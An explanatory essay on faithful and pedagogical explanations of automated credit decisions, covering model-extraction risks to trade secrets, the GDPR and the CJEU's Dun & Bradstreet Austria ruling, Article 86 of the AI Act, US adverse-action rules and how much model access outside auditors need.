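All three measures depend only on the model's scores, though people often describe faithfulness as more than agreement with those scores. Dhaini and colleagues define it as accuracy about a model's internal workings but measure it with sufficiency, comprehensiveness and variants of the two. Pinto and Paquette suggest testing faithfulness by asking people to predict a model's outputs from an explanation.

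An explanation can pass that test and still be wrong about the mechanism. Suppose someone explains the two-layer loan network like this: "D is worth two points, A, B and C are worth one each, and four points gets you the loan." A reader could use this to predict all sixteen decisions correctly, but the network doesn't add up points this way. The explanation describes the one-unit network that makes the same decisions.

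Lobet and Chiaromonte point out that several explanations can fit a model's local behaviour equally well when its inputs are correlated. An auditor can tell these explanations apart by querying the model with unusual combinations of inputs, but this may take too many queries if many inputs are correlated.

The two loan networks make the same decision on every input, so no query can tell them apart. But an engineer with access to the two-layer network can take an applicant with only D, whom the network refuses, and force h1 to fire. The final sum then rises from 2 to 4, and the network approves the loan. The explanation "D and at least two of A, B and C" predicts this approval if h1 carries out the "at least two" test. The points explanation doesn't include such a test, so it can't predict the result.

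## Why does the distinction matter in law and in audits?

A bank that has to explain a refusal already has its network's weights, so it can produce either kind of explanation. But it may worry about how much the explanation would reveal to competitors. Edwards and Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that pedagogical explanations could ease this conflict between explanation and secrecy.

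### The trade-secret argument

Their argument starts from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. A similar right had existed since 1995, but people rarely used it, probably because companies could object that an answer would expose trade secrets. Under one of the GDPR's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its articles, companies can still raise this objection but should not use it to withhold all information.

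Because a pedagogical explanation needs only queries to the model, Edwards and Veale expect it to raise fewer objections about trade secrets. If a company lets customers query its model online, outsiders might even build explanations without its approval.

That is an advantage for outsiders, but it helps the bank less, because the bank already has full access and cares about what it discloses. A competitor learns the same thing from the rule "Approve if D is yes and at least two of A, B and C are yes" whether DeepRED derived it from the network's activations or TREPAN learned it from queries.

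Whether a pedagogical explanation protects the bank's secret also depends on what the secret is. If the bank wants to hide how its network is built, a pedagogical explanation protects it, because the two-layer and one-unit loan networks produce identical outputs. But a competitor would probably care more about which applicants the bank accepts, and an accurate explanation of the whole model reveals that.

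### Can a rival rebuild the model from its explanations?

Edwards and Veale think a rival could not easily use pedagogical explanations to build an equally good model. Most such explanations cover one case, so a copy would work only for people similar to the one in that case. They also assume that a readable copy would be less accurate than the original. They suggest limiting how much a company explains to any one person.

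However, explanations of single cases can reveal a simple model completely. Suppose a credit model adds up its inputs, and the bank explains each score with marginal Shapley values. The value for question *i* is then $w_i(x_i - m_i)$, where $w_i$ is the weight, $x_i$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and $m_i$ is the share of applicants who answer yes. A rival obtains two explanations, one for a person with yes for everything and one for a person with no for everything, and subtracts:

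$$w_i(1 - m_i) - w_i(0 - m_i) = w_i$$

This gives the rival every weight.

Counterfactual explanations can also reveal a lot. Suppose an applicant with four noes asks the bank that uses the loan network what changes would have got her a loan. The bank sends a letter listing all the smallest sets of changes: a yes for A, B and D, for A, C and D, or for B, C and D. Because these are the smallest sets, nobody with fewer than three yeses can get a loan. Because the list is complete, neither can someone with only A, B and C. A reader can work out fifteen of the sixteen possible decisions from this one letter, all except the decision for an applicant with four yeses. If the letter gave only one of the three sets, the reader could still work out twelve.

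Larger models are harder to expose, but a rival doesn't need a readable copy. TREPAN uses a network's answers to grow a tree, and a rival could use the same answers to train another network. Edwards and Veale cite work on such copying by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, and describe the copying as feasible with significant financial resources. Small models can cost much less to copy. Tramèr and colleagues needed only 1,150 queries to reproduce a decision tree for credit risk that ran on a commercial service.

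The risk therefore depends mostly on how complicated the model is, how many answers the company gives, and how precise they are. A bank that sends each applicant one short letter reveals far less than a service that returns exact scores to anyone who asks. Edwards and Veale's claim is reasonable when a company explains a complicated model sparingly, but it doesn't hold for pedagogical explanations in general.

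Companies also fear that applicants will game a model they understand, but Edwards and Veale consider this exaggerated. If secrecy is all that prevents abuse, people with money and influence may already have found a way around it. And prisoners who take courses to improve their chances of parole may benefit from the courses themselves.

### The transparency fallacy

Edwards and Veale also doubt that explanations help people much, even when companies provide them. They warn of a "transparency fallacy", which they compare to online consent. People routinely accept privacy policies they haven't read and can't negotiate, so their consent protects them very little. Similarly, most people lack the time, money and expertise to use an explanation, and those who do understand it may have no power to change the decision.

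Another difficulty is that data protection law gives rights to individuals, while the harm often falls on groups. An applicant might learn that she needed a yes for D without finding out that hardly anyone from her neighbourhood has one. Edwards and Veale would rather have systems built better from the start, and give regulators and campaign groups the power to review a whole system. They point to parts of the GDPR that could support this, such as impact assessments and certification.

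This is a strong argument against relying on explanations alone, but a weaker one against having them at all, since a refused applicant may need an explanation to discover a mistake in her record. But getting one can take years, as a case from Austria shows.

### What must a company explain?

A mobile phone operator refused a woman, known in court as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company claimed trade secrecy and lost in October 2019, but disclosed nothing more. It had already given CK information suggesting that her credit was very good, and had told her that it gave certain facts about her "equal weighting".

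A court in Vienna then had to decide what the company had to disclose to her. The court's expert recommended disclosing her data, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also recommended showing her a list of scores from the six months before and after her assessment, so that she could check the explanation.

The Vienna court asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) for guidance. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The company must explain even a complex model. For an assessment like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to say how far different data would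 have changed the result.

A pedagogical explanation can meet that standard. The bank could query its network with altered versions of an applicant's form and tell her which changes would have led to approval. Its letter would be the same whether it used the two-layer or the one-unit loan network. The judges' suggestion about changed data is evidence that "actually applied" doesn't require a description of the mechanism, though the phrase might seem to.

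The phrase does create a problem for surrogates. A tree that matches a network on 95 percent of applicants will give a different decision for the other 5 percent, and can reach the same decision for a different reason. An explanation of the surrogate alone would describe principles that the bank had not applied. Before relying on a surrogate, the bank should check each change the surrogate suggests by querying the real network.

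The CJEU also ruled that a company wanting to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the competent authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law can't settle the question in advance, so the CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

This weakens the case for using pedagogical explanations to protect secrets. A company can no longer settle a dispute just by claiming secrecy, and an authority that receives the weights can check an explanation without showing the weights to the applicant. Edwards and Veale's point still matters to an applicant who wants an explanation without a legal dispute.

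### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a newer right to an explanation. They can ask for one when a decision relies on certain high-risk AI systems and has legal or similarly significant effects, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must explain the AI's role in reaching the decision and the decision's main elements.

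The act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. Shortly before, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, including the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For the systems covered by Article 86, the postponed rules apply from 2 December 2027. The amendment did not postpone Article 86 itself, so the right formally applies already.

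In December 2026 it was still unclear whether anyone could use it yet. An organisation could argue that its system doesn't count as high-risk until the classification rules apply. The amended act also appears to exempt systems on the market before the high-risk rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* described the treatment of existing systems as a structural gap while the amendment was being negotiated.

 

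A query-based surrogate could supply only part of what Article 86 requires. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) discusses Article 86 alongside a counterfactual in which a loan $16,000 smaller would have been approved. This counterfactual identifies one of the main elements of the decision but doesn't explain the AI system's role. An applicant would also need to know whether a bank employee reviewed the model's output and could have overruled it, and neither queries nor weights contain that information.

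Article 86 may not cover loans, because it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, argues that the Consumer Credit Directive already does. When a lender uses automated processing to assess someone, the directive entitles that person to a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. Queries can show the effect on the decision but not the risks, because explaining those requires information such as how often the model misjudges borrowers.

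Górski also doubts that technical explanations are enough. A customer might learn that her age contributed 40 percent towards a refusal without learning whether the lender was allowed to consider it. Górski therefore wants the right to an explanation to include a legal justification of the decision. This would help someone contest a refusal, but it couldn't replace an explanation of the model, because a lender could write a convincing justification for a refusal that its model had made for some other reason.

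### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the rule doesn't require a decompositional explanation.

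A surrogate could still produce an unlawful notice. Suppose the bank's network uses D, and every past applicant had either both D and another factor, E, or neither. A surrogate that uses E instead of D would match every past decision, but a notice based on it would name a factor that the network does not use. The bank could catch this error by querying the network about an applicant with D but not E. Even with the right factors, the method of ranking them affects which ones appear in the notice, as Shanklin and colleagues' example of a misleading credit notice shows.

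### How much access do auditors need?

An outside auditor can't choose freely between the two kinds of explanation, because the company controls access to the model. Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit, because auditors limited to them can't study the system's components separately and learn little about how to fix the failures they find. Auditors who have the weights can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, examine activations, and train the model further to check for abilities it doesn't normally show.

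Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see information about how developers built and tested the system. They propose technical, physical and legal safeguards for company secrets. For example, auditors could run their analyses on the company's computers without being able to download the weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that query access is the minimum for an informative audit. Auditors can easily repeat queries, can use them on any kind of model, and get evidence about the system itself instead of a description of it. Query access also carries fewer risks for the company than handing over the weights. The paper leaves open when auditors need more, so its position is compatible with the view that query access is necessary but not sufficient.

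The paper describes the results of query-based audits as guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice. That guarantee covers only the inputs the auditor tries, and only if the company lets the auditor query the system it uses on its customers. Edwards and Veale mention that a company might secretly switch systems, and suggest that cryptographic checks could help detect this. Auditors who have the model's weights can run it themselves, but they still have to verify that the company uses the same weights for real decisions.

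How much access to a model an auditor needs depends on what the audit is meant to establish. An auditor can compare how often a lender approves two groups by submitting a representative set of applications and counting the approvals in each group. But the auditor needs the weights, or some reliable assumption about the model, to rule out an exception that affects one applicant in a trillion.

Access to the weights doesn't guarantee a better audit. In the AuditBench experiments, tools that only query the model helped the investigator more than tools that read activations, though the experiments didn't test everything an auditor can do with the weights, such as training the model further.

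### What access did outside evaluators have in 2025 and 2026?

Some evaluators have had more than query access to a model but less than access to its weights. In 2025, the independent evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. OpenAI gave METR some background information about the model and let it read the model's reasoning traces, the text it writes while working towards an answer. These traces can reveal plans that don't appear in the final answer, but they are still model output, so an explanation based on them is pedagogical.

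An outside regulator investigating an incident typically has less access than this, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act gives the EU's AI Office stronger powers over some systems. These include systems built on a general-purpose model by the company or corporate group that developed the model, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The AI Office can inspect companies' premises, order companies to provide access to their systems and explain them, and appoint independent experts and auditors to help. The provision on access doesn't mention weights, so its value for decompositional explanations will depend partly on what the AI Office asks to see.
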